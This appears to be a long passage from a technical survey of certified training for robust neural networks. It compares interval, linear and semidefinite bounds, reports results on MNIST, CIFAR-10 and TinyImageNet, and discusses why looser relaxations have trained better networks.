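The worst-case score is 0 for the right class and the upper bound on the margin for each wrong class. The cross-entropy loss on these scores is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball, as in Wong and Kolter's linear training. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½.

The radius also starts at 0 and rises slowly, because the boxes of an untrained network are very large. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 multiplies the radius by 10, regardless of their signs. At a radius of 0, the worst-case scores give the same loss as the ordinary ones, and the weights can adjust as the boxes grow. Gowal and colleagues found this schedule necessary. They also found that cross-entropy worked better than the hinge loss, and that training at a larger radius than the test radius could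 help. Their best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

### The cost of a training step

The centre and the radius each need one matrix multiplication per layer, so the bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues timed an epoch of training on MNIST for a small convolutional network on a single graphics card. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds. Training on Wong and colleagues' linear bound took 120 seconds, even with random vectors to speed it up.

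Each step of the 2018 semidefinite training on MNIST uses the Lanczos algorithm to compute nine eigenvectors, one for each pair of classes that the step updates. Each matrix-vector multiplication in the algorithm takes about as much arithmetic as passing one image through the first layer twice. If an eigenvector takes 30 multiplications, the nine require the equivalent of about 540 passes, regardless of batch size. Interval bounds need two extra passes per image, or 200 for a batch of 100.

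On a network this small, the two methods need similar amounts of arithmetic, although a graphics card can process a batch of images at once but must do the Lanczos steps one after another. The difference grows with the number of classes. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs, and updating one class's pairs per step would take 199 eigenvectors, whereas with IBP only the last layer gets larger. Depth matters even more, because the gradient SDP bound covers only one hidden layer, while IBP needs two more multiplications for each additional layer.

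### The first results

Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks of three sizes, the largest with 230,000 hidden neurons. They certified the networks with Tjeng and colleagues' exact search so that the choice of certificate would not favour one training method over another. They allowed ten minutes per image and used a linear program when the search ran out of time. The table compares their certified errors with the best earlier ones for single networks.

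| Task | Radius | Best earlier result | IBP, exact search | IBP, interval bound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

IBP did worse than linear training only on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. In the other three rows, the interval bound alone came within 0.7 percentage points of the exact search. Training had tightened the interval bounds, which Wong and Kolter had dismissed as too loose.

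The team also trained the first network with a useful certificate on ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. Its certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Its clean error was 84%, while ordinary training gave 49%.

### Mixing linear and interval bounds

Linear bounds do badly on interval-trained networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and certified it at a radius of 0.3. The certified error was 10.68% with interval bounds, 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's linear bound, and 65.26% with CROWN, a linear method that is usually tighter.

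The linear bound can be looser than the interval because Wong and Kolter's lower line passes below zero. For a pre-activation between −1 and 2, this line has slope ⅔ and allows a ReLU output as low as −0.67, whereas the interval's lower limit is 0, the true minimum. The full triangle excludes negative outputs, but it requires solving a linear program.

Zhang and colleagues combined interval and linear bounds in CROWN-IBP. A forward pass with intervals bounds every hidden neuron. A backward pass with linear bounds then starts from the margins and uses the interval bounds to compute the final bound. Most of the computation in earlier training with linear bounds went into backward passes for the hidden neurons, which CROWN-IBP doesn't need. On a small MNIST network, it took an eighth of the time and a quarter of the memory of Wong and colleagues' method.

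The loss uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds, with weight β on the linear one. The average is a valid upper bound because both of the bounds are. Training can begin with β = 1, when the intervals are loosest, and reduce β as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues reached a certified error of 7.02% on MNIST at radius 0.3, compared with 8.55% for IBP. On CIFAR-10 they reached 46.03% at radius 2/255, which matched the best result from training on linear bounds, and 66.94% at 8/255.

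Better engineering then helped plain IBP catch up. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues showed in 2021 how to choose starting weights that keep the boxes from exploding, and added batch normalisation and a penalty on box growth. With these changes, IBP certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, a certified error of 65.03%. Their seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, became the standard for later comparisons.

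### Smaller boxes and blended losses

IBP and CROWN-IBP both minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The methods that followed minimise a loss that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, so the proof comes only from a branch-and-bound verifier run after training.

SABR (2023) runs a PGD attack and then places a small box of radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1, around the point it finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. It passes only this box through the network. MTL-IBP (2024) computes the loss at the attacked point and the interval loss for the whole ball, and minimises (1 − α) times the first plus α times the second. The closely related CC-IBP blends the margins instead of the losses.

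In the two-neuron network, the margin is z₁ + z₂ − 1, and its true maximum at the origin with ε = 0.4 is −0.2. Suppose PGD finds the point (0.4, 0), where the margin reaches this maximum. Full interval propagation gives 0.6. SABR with τ = 1/8 uses a box of radius 0.05 around (0.35, 0) and gives −0.1, while CC-IBP with α = 0.1 gives −0.12. Training on the SABR or CC-IBP value constrains the weights much less than training on 0.6 would. However, either value can fall below the true maximum if PGD misses the worst point, so neither proves robustness.

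On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues' version of IBP reached 66.84% clean accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy. SABR's original paper later reported 79.24% and 62.84%, and MTL-IBP's reported 80.11% and 63.24%. The certified accuracy of these newer networks depends heavily on the verifier. CROWN's linear bounds alone certify about 51% of images for the MTL-IBP network, and the search through neuron states adds the other 12 percentage points, whereas at 8/255 the search adds less than one point.

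### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones. Two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of that accuracy by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both use an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compares the teacher's and student's features, the activations just before the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's on perturbed ones. It takes the student's features at the attacked point, extends each into a range by a fraction α of the distance to its interval limits, and penalises whichever end is further from the teacher's feature. The table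 gives averages over six training runs.

| Task | Radius | CC-IBP, clean | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, clean | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

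De Palma reports statistically significant improvements in certified accuracy in every setting except at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The gains are modest, but the repeated runs make them credible. A teacher trained only on clean images gave worse results, so the teacher's robustness matters.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, has the form of MTL-IBP, but in the attack term the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean image rather than the label. The interval term still uses the true label.

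Using the teacher's probabilities as labels gives the attack term a finite target. If the teacher gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.05, the term is smallest when the student's logit for the right class exceeds its logit for the other by ln 18, or about 2.9. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, though they don't test this explanation separately.

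They also found that too much weight on the interval bounds lowers certified accuracy. As they reduced α on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once α dropped below a certain value.

In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. But CC-Dist used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and it had averaged 64.43% in De Palma's own runs, so most of the difference seems to come from tuning.

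### How much of the progress is tuning

Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field has misjudged its progress by comparing single networks. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and earlier papers usually reported only one such trade-off, often tuned by hand. The team instead ran an automated search, with 300 training runs per method and task, for networks that no other network beat on both measures. They certified the best ones with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

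The table compares figures from the literature with a retuned network of similar or better quality. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, literature | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuned | TinyImageNet at 1/255, literature | TinyImageNet at 1/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 25.92%, 17.87% | 34.24%, 20.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 76.78%, 59.86% | 25.62%, 17.93% | 32.38%, 20.71% |
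| SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 81.96%, 64.11% | 28.85%, 20.46% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 79.95%, 63.99% | 37.56%, 26.09% | 39.80%, 30.45% |

The older methods improved greatly, but SABR and MTL-IBP still clearly outperform them at these small radii. At 8/255, all four methods perform about equally. One retuned IBP network certifies 35.35% of images, and the best MTL-IBP network shown certifies 35.27%. Much of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP came from giving the ordinary loss more weight for longer, a step that later papers had dropped.

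These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is common in the field. When they repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set, the results were almost always worse. Results also varied between runs with the same settings, with standard deviations of up to half a percentage point.

The next table lists the highest certified accuracies in the three 2026 papers, with a more accurate alternative where one exists. All the networks use ReLUs.

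| Task | Radius | Highest certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Method | Alternative: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | AD-CERT | – |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.00% | 98.52% | IBP, retuned | AD-CERT: 98.85%, 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08% | 79.21% | AD-CERT | SABR, retuned: 81.96%, 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% | 53.69% | AD-CERT | SABR, retuned: 56.06%, 34.26% |
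| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 30.67% | 39.75% | MTL-IBP, retuned | CC-Dist: 43.86%, 27.61% |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the table uses the figure from AD-CERT's main results, which is slightly below the 65.20% in its direct comparison with CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks on all five tasks, but they compared it with results from before the retuning. Their 28.19% on TinyImageNet is well below the retuned MTL-IBP network's figure. The differences on MNIST are too small to be meaningful, and Kaulen and colleagues think interval methods have probably reached their limit on MNIST at a radius of 0.3.

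Certification, like training, now takes a lot of compute. Certifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, while the search that produced them took 237. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds per image reduced certification to 208 hours without changing the networks' ranking. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future methods aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of relying on longer searches.

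### Beside semidefinite training

The table puts the semidefinite results next to the interval ones, with accuracies converted to errors. The radii are for the ℓ∞ ball except in the last row.

| Training | Architecture | Task, radius | Clean error | Certified error | Training cost | Certified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SDP bound | 500 hidden neurons, fully connected | MNIST, 0.1 | 4.2% | 35% | 9 eigenvectors per step | Gradient SDP bound |
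| Same network | Same | MNIST, 0.1 | 4.2% | 20% | Same | Activation SDP bound |
| Linear bound | Same | MNIST, 0.1 | Above 4.2% | 26% | About one backward pass per wrong class | Linear bound |
| Linear bound | Convolutional | MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 80 × ordinary | Exact search |
| IBP, 2018 | Convolutional | MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.23% | 2.3 × ordinary | Exact search |
| AD-CERT | CNN7 | MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75% | 1.47% | Attack, IBP and a teacher pass | Branch and bound |
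| AD-CERT | CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79% | 34.92% | Same | Branch and bound |
| AD-CERT | CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31% | 64.16% | Same | Branch and bound |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | CNN7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 60.25% | 69.33% | Attack and IBP | Branch and bound |
| Semidefinite sandwich layers | Four hidden layers | 121 UCI tasks, Euclidean 72/255 | 27.8% | 44.1% | Gradient descent, no solver | One forward pass |

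The first three rows share an architecture, dataset and radius, so we can fairly compare semidefinite with linear training. The two rows for convolutional networks come from the same experiments by Gowal and colleagues and use the same verifier, so we can also compare linear with interval training, though the compute ratios in those rows were measured on the smallest network. The last row can't be compared with any other because its data and norm are both different.

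Comparing the SDP-trained network's 35% with IBP's 2.23% would be misleading, because the SDP-trained network has two fully connected layers of weights, while the interval-trained networks are deeper and use convolutions. Architecture alone makes a large difference, as the earlier PGD results for adversarially trained networks showed. The certificate also matters, since the first two rows of the table differ only in that.

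A better certificate could not close the whole gap, however, because the SDP-trained network's clean error of 4.2% is already above IBP's certified error.

A controlled comparison would require training the 500-neuron network on interval bounds and certifying it with the same methods as the SDP-trained one. No one appears to have published this experiment, although it would need very little computing time. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with ordinary, adversarial and linear training, but not with semidefinite training. Conversely, CNN7 can't be trained on the gradient SDP bound because it is too deep.

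Linear training allows an indirect comparison between IBP and semidefinite training. It did about as well as semidefinite training on the 500-neuron network when both were certified with the activation SDP bound, and IBP did better than linear training on convolutional networks. This suggests that IBP would at least be competitive with semidefinite training on the small network, but the ranking might change with the architecture. The main reason to prefer interval training over semidefinite training is therefore that it can handle larger networks. The evidence that it produces better weights for the same network is much weaker.

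### The price in clean accuracy

The main criticism of interval training is that it reduces a network's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In the distillation papers, each student has a teacher with the same architecture, so comparing their accuracy measures this reduction directly.

| Task | Radius | Teacher, clean | AD-CERT student, clean | Teacher under attack | Student under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
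| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% |

The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Clean accuracy barely drops on MNIST but drops by as much as 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma's student model lost 23 points in that setting, starting from a more accurate teacher.

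One reply is that the comparison should count only the answers that stay correct under attack. By that measure, the AD-CERT student loses five percentage points rather than 20 at 8/255, because many of the teacher's additional correct answers change when the image is attacked. This is a good reply for a system that expects attackers, but not for one whose inputs are nearly always clean.

Defenders can also point out that very little of the teachers' robustness has been proved. On the first 500 test images, De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255. But a verifier timeout doesn't show that the network is fragile, and faster verifiers would weaken this argument. The TinyImageNet teacher already had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on 500 images.

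At small radii, newer methods sacrifice less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 67% with Shi and colleagues' IBP to about 82% with retuned SABR, and certified accuracy rose too. Kaulen and colleagues add that users can choose their own trade-off between clean and certified accuracy instead of accepting the one a paper reported.

None of these responses removes the problem at larger radii, where Kaulen and colleagues find that progress has stalled. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit there. SortNet, an older design without ReLUs whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, still has the highest certified accuracy (40.39%) in Melis and colleagues' comparison at 8/255. Li and colleagues list a forerunner with 40.06%. Its neurons compute the largest difference between any input coordinate and its weight, so changing every coordinate by ε changes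 the output by at most ε. But SortNet's clean accuracy is 54.84%, which is about the same as that of the interval-trained networks and lower than that of adversarially trained ones.

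## Why looser bounds have trained better networks

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet training on them has produced most of the best certified ReLU networks for the ℓ∞ ball. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) studied this paradox in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same networks on five relaxations and looking for properties other than tightness that could explain the results.

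### One network, five relaxations

Two of the five relaxations, the interval bound and Wong and Kolter's linear bound, are already familiar. The latter, here called DeepZ, encloses a switching ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN keeps DeepZ's upper line but picks the lower line separately for each neuron, using either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ s, whichever encloses the smaller area. The hBox relaxation puts intervals around switching neurons and treats everything else exactly. The fifth is a form of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear bound on the margins throughout training instead of shifting towards intervals.

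Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on a normally trained MNIST network, using 100 radii from 0 to 0.07. The second column of the table converts their scores to the average share of digits certified. The other columns describe small convolutional networks trained on each relaxation for a radius of 0.3 and certified with the same one.

| Relaxation | Certified on an ordinary network | Certified after training | PGD accuracy after training |
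|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 10% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| hBox | 25% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| CROWN-IBP, pure | 31% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| DeepZ | 43% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 48% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

The ranking after training is almost the reverse of the ranking by tightness, but part of the difference in certified accuracy may come from the certificates. Under PGD, the DeepZ network is less than three points behind the interval network, and certifying it with CROWN raises its certified accuracy to 74.0%. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 74.0% and 87.0%.

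In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by certifying every network with a branch-and-bound verifier. On a smaller MNIST network at the same radius, interval training gave 77.2% certified accuracy, and training with CROWN (which they call DeepPoly, a mathematically identical relaxation) gave 66.7%. PGD accuracy was almost the same as certified accuracy for both networks, so the interval-trained network really was more robust.

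The paradox mostly disappears at small radii. At a radius of 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues found almost no difference between interval, DeepZ and CROWN training on the convolutional network. On a fully connected network with four hidden layers, DeepZ training gave a certified accuracy of 92.5% and interval training 89.5%. A better certificate could have raised the interval-trained network's figure to at most 90.7%, its accuracy under PGD attack.

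This weakens the earlier indirect argument that interval training would be competitive with semidefinite training on Raghunathan and colleagues' fully connected network. Interval training's advantage over linear training on convolutional networks doesn't seem to carry over to fully connected networks at this radius.

### What a perfect optimiser would do

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for the tighter one certify at least as many examples as the best weights for the looser one. This is because the tighter relaxation, applied to the looser one's best weights, certifies every example that the looser one does, and its own best weights do at least as well. So if training on the tighter relaxation gives a worse result, the optimiser has failed to find the best weights.

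The theorem ranks only two of the five relaxations, hBox and intervals. On the fully connected network at radius 0.3, hBox training reached 57.0%, while ten interval runs averaged 70.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This gap is strong evidence of an optimisation failure, even though Jovanović and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the hBox run.

The argument is incomplete for CROWN and DeepZ, because both can be looser than intervals on an interval-trained network, so there may be no weights that let them certify 86.8% of digits. Computing the interval bound as well and keeping the smaller of the two would make the theorem apply to them. The theorem also covers only the examples being counted, so perfect optimisation on the training images could still give worse results on test images.

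### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failures to two properties of the training loss as a function of the weights. The first is continuity. An example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one neuron, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the only weight to train. When w is between −1 and 1, the neuron is inactive for some inputs and active for others, and the lowest possible output is 1.

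For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the lower line z ≥ 0, and its lower bound on the output is exactly 1. For w > 0, it uses z ≥ s, and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. An optimiser that starts at w = 0.1 and follows the local slope to raise the bound will increase w, and it must reach w = 1 to bring the bound back to 1. Lowering w by 0.1 would have been enough, but the gradient at w = 0.1 doesn't reflect the higher bound at w ≤ 0.

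The hBox relaxation's bounds jump where a neuron stops switching between off and on. Suppose two identical neurons compute ReLU(x + w) for x in [−1, 1], so their difference is always zero. While the neurons can switch, hBox bounds each one separately, and its lower bound on their difference falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, so hBox treats them exactly and the bound jumps to 0.

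Interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l rises to zero and approaches 0 as u falls to zero, so its bounding lines converge to the exact ReLU in both cases.

### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ is continuous but still trains badly, so Jovanović and colleagues need a second property, which they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and examine how complicated the final bounds are as functions of δ.

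Interval and hBox bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every switching neuron, and u and l both depend on δ, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. With M neurons in each of H hidden layers, the degree can reach 2·3^(H−1)·M^H, which is more than a trillion for four layers of 400 neurons. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

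The degree is only a worst-case limit, and a function of high degree can still be easy to optimise. Jovanović and colleagues also show gradient descent getting stuck on tiny networks under CROWN and DeepZ, but they picked these networks out of a random sample as the clearest illustrations of the problem.

Their measurements during training are better evidence for the jumps than for sensitivity. Every 50 steps, they computed the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction and looked for changes more than ten times as large as the neighbouring ones. The hBox loss had many jumps early in training and fewer as neurons stopped switching, while the CROWN loss kept jumping for longer. For sensitivity, they only counted the layers with switching neurons and put that number into the formula for the degree.

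### Repairing one property at a time

Jovanović and colleagues tried many combinations of upper and lower lines to remove the jumps and sensitivity that may cause the poor results, but none trained better networks than intervals did. Fixing one property tended to worsen another. For example, always using CROWN's lower line z ≥ s for switching neurons removes the jump between the two lines but creates a new one where a neuron turns off. Using the same line for neurons that are always off removes that jump too, but makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN.

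A more controlled experiment added jumps to interval bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. The others widened each interval by an amount that rises from 0 to ω and then jumps back to 0, F times per unit, so their bounds are always tighter than the fixed version's. The table gives average certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 over four runs.

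| ω | No jumps | F = 1 | F = 10 | F = 100 | F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 32.7% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

The tighter bound trains a better network when there are few jumps, but training collapses to a trivial 11.3% when there are many large ones. The experiment shows that jumps can ruin training, but it can't show how much of CROWN's deficit they cause.

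### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the loss but not the relaxation. They used Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over randomly perturbed weights θ + ξ, where each entry of ξ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast.

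In the one-neuron example, setting σ = 0.1 changes the slope of the bound at w = 0.1 from 1 to about −1.6. An optimiser that maximises the bound now lowers w, which is the right direction. If σ is too small, the bad local optima remain, and if it is too large, the loss becomes almost flat.

The average has no usable formula, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) perturbs the weights in pairs of opposite directions and moves them towards the side with the lower loss, without differentiating the bound. The table compares the certified accuracy of PGPE and ordinary gradient training on a three-layer network.

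| Task | Radius | Interval, gradient | CROWN, gradient | Interval, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Under PGPE, CROWN beats intervals in every row, as the explanation predicts, although by less than half a point at the larger radii. Ordinary interval training is still the best method at those radii. The comparison between PGPE and ordinary gradients is less controlled, because only the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

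The second estimator, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weights. It needs only two samples per step, so it can train larger networks. The next table gives certified accuracy for five-layer networks. The MTL-IBP method blends an attack loss with an interval loss.

| Task and network | Radius | Interval | MTL-IBP | CROWN, no smoothing | CROWN, RGS |
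|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

At small radii, CROWN with RGS beats the best interval-based methods on the same architecture. But smoothing accounts for little of its lead over plain intervals on CIFAR-10, because CROWN was almost eight points ahead without smoothing and RGS added less than two. After retuning by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP also beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at this radius.

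RGS is also weak evidence about jumps, because averaged gradients still miss them. In the one-neuron example, the gradient is 1 to the right of the jump and 0 to the left, so the average at w = 0.1 is still positive and the optimiser still moves the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't follow the smoothed loss when the original is discontinuous. Its success shows that networks can be trained with tight relaxations, but the PGPE results are a better test of why such training had failed.

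At the larger radii, CROWN with RGS still does worse than plain intervals. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need the stronger regularisation of interval bounds to become certifiable there. However, their verifier certified nearly every image on which the attack failed (25.25% against 25.93% on CIFAR-10), so the network lacked robustness rather than certifiability. Starting from interval-trained weights raised the results to 88.69% on MNIST and 29.25% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the interval-trained starting points, which suggests that ordinary starting weights were part of the problem.

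These methods take far more computing time than interval training. PGPE with CROWN took about 540 GPU-hours on an MNIST network with only 5,200 parameters. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, RGS took about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP. RGS itself only doubles the computation, and most of the rest comes from CROWN. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7, the larger architecture behind the best interval results, because it required too much computation.

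Continuity and smoothness have nevertheless become a widely accepted explanation. In 2026, De Palma gave them as the reason the loosest relaxations did best. Balauca and colleagues are more cautious and say there may be other causes.

### Which functions a relaxation can certify exactly

Researchers have also studied, separately from optimisation, which functions can be represented by a network that a relaxation bounds exactly on every input box. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this is impossible with interval bounds for some non-invertible functions. The simplest example is |x|. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it gets an interval upper bound of 2 for x between −1 and 1, although its maximum there is 1. No other ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every box either.

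*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to tighter relaxations. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, interval bounds can be exact if the function is monotonic. The triangle relaxation can also be exact if the function is convex, and it allows exponentially more networks for the same function than a relaxation with a single fixed lower line does. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks if the optimisation difficulties were overcome.

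No relaxation that encloses neurons one at a time can exactly bound even the two-input function max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation lets the ReLU reach ½ at x = y = 1, so its upper bound is 1.5 instead of 1. Deeper networks don't help, because near some point on the line x = y, every neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line, and the whole network reduces there to this one-neuron formula.

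Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied relaxations that enclose several neurons together. Even the tightest such relaxation has an arbitrarily large error on some networks if it handles one layer at a time. But every continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a network that this relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. For example, max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y, so when x and y are at most 1, the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y gives the exact upper bound of 1.

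The general construction isn't practical because it adds layers that clip the output to its true range, which has to be known in advance. Mao and colleagues suggest training on multi-neuron relaxations but leave the algorithms to future work.

These theorems probably explain little of the training results. Interval bounds can't represent |x| exactly, yet training with them still produces some of the best networks. Baader and colleagues also cite a proof that interval-certified networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A classifier needs only negative margins around its inputs, which doesn't require exact bounds.

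### What this implies for semidefinite bounds

None of these experiments included a semidefinite bound. Jovanović and colleagues left out semidefinite methods because those methods are limited to smaller networks, and Balauca and colleagues tested only interval and linear bounds. Any conclusion about semidefinite training drawn from these experiments is therefore an inference.

The gradient SDP bound should not have jumps, because its training penalty depends on the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), which changes only slightly when a symmetric matrix changes slightly. The penalty can have kinks where the largest eigenvalue repeats. For example, a matrix with t and −t on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has largest eigenvalue |t|, which has a kink at t = 0. Good values of c can lie at such kinks, as in the earlier two-neuron proof, where the largest eigenvalue is zero and occurs twice. But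 ReLUs also put kinks in ordinary losses, and gradient methods usually work despite them.

Sensitivity should not be a problem either. With the outgoing weights fixed, M is linear in the incoming weights, and the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the matrix. The penalty is therefore convex in the incoming weights and c together, so when only these vary, every local minimum is a global one. The full training loss is not convex, but the penalty should be much easier to optimize than a ratio of high-degree polynomials. Discontinuity therefore can't explain why researchers did not take this kind of training further. The documented obstacles are the amount of computation it needs and its restriction to one hidden layer.

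The activation SDP bound works at any depth and couples neurons, so the theorem about one-at-a-time relaxations doesn't apply to it. For the maximum on the unit square, it gives (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, which is much closer to the exact value of 1 than the triangle relaxation's 1.5. With the triangle constraints added, it is at least as tight as the triangle relaxation, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well by training on it.

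A real optimiser might have trouble with the limits on hidden neurons. Dathathri and colleagues certified many more digits with limits from CROWN than with interval limits. But CROWN's limits can jump as the weights change, and the semidefinite bound would then jump too. PGPE could smooth these jumps without derivatives, but with the batch size and number of perturbed networks that Balauca and colleagues used on MNIST, each training step would require solving about 1.2 million semidefinite programs.
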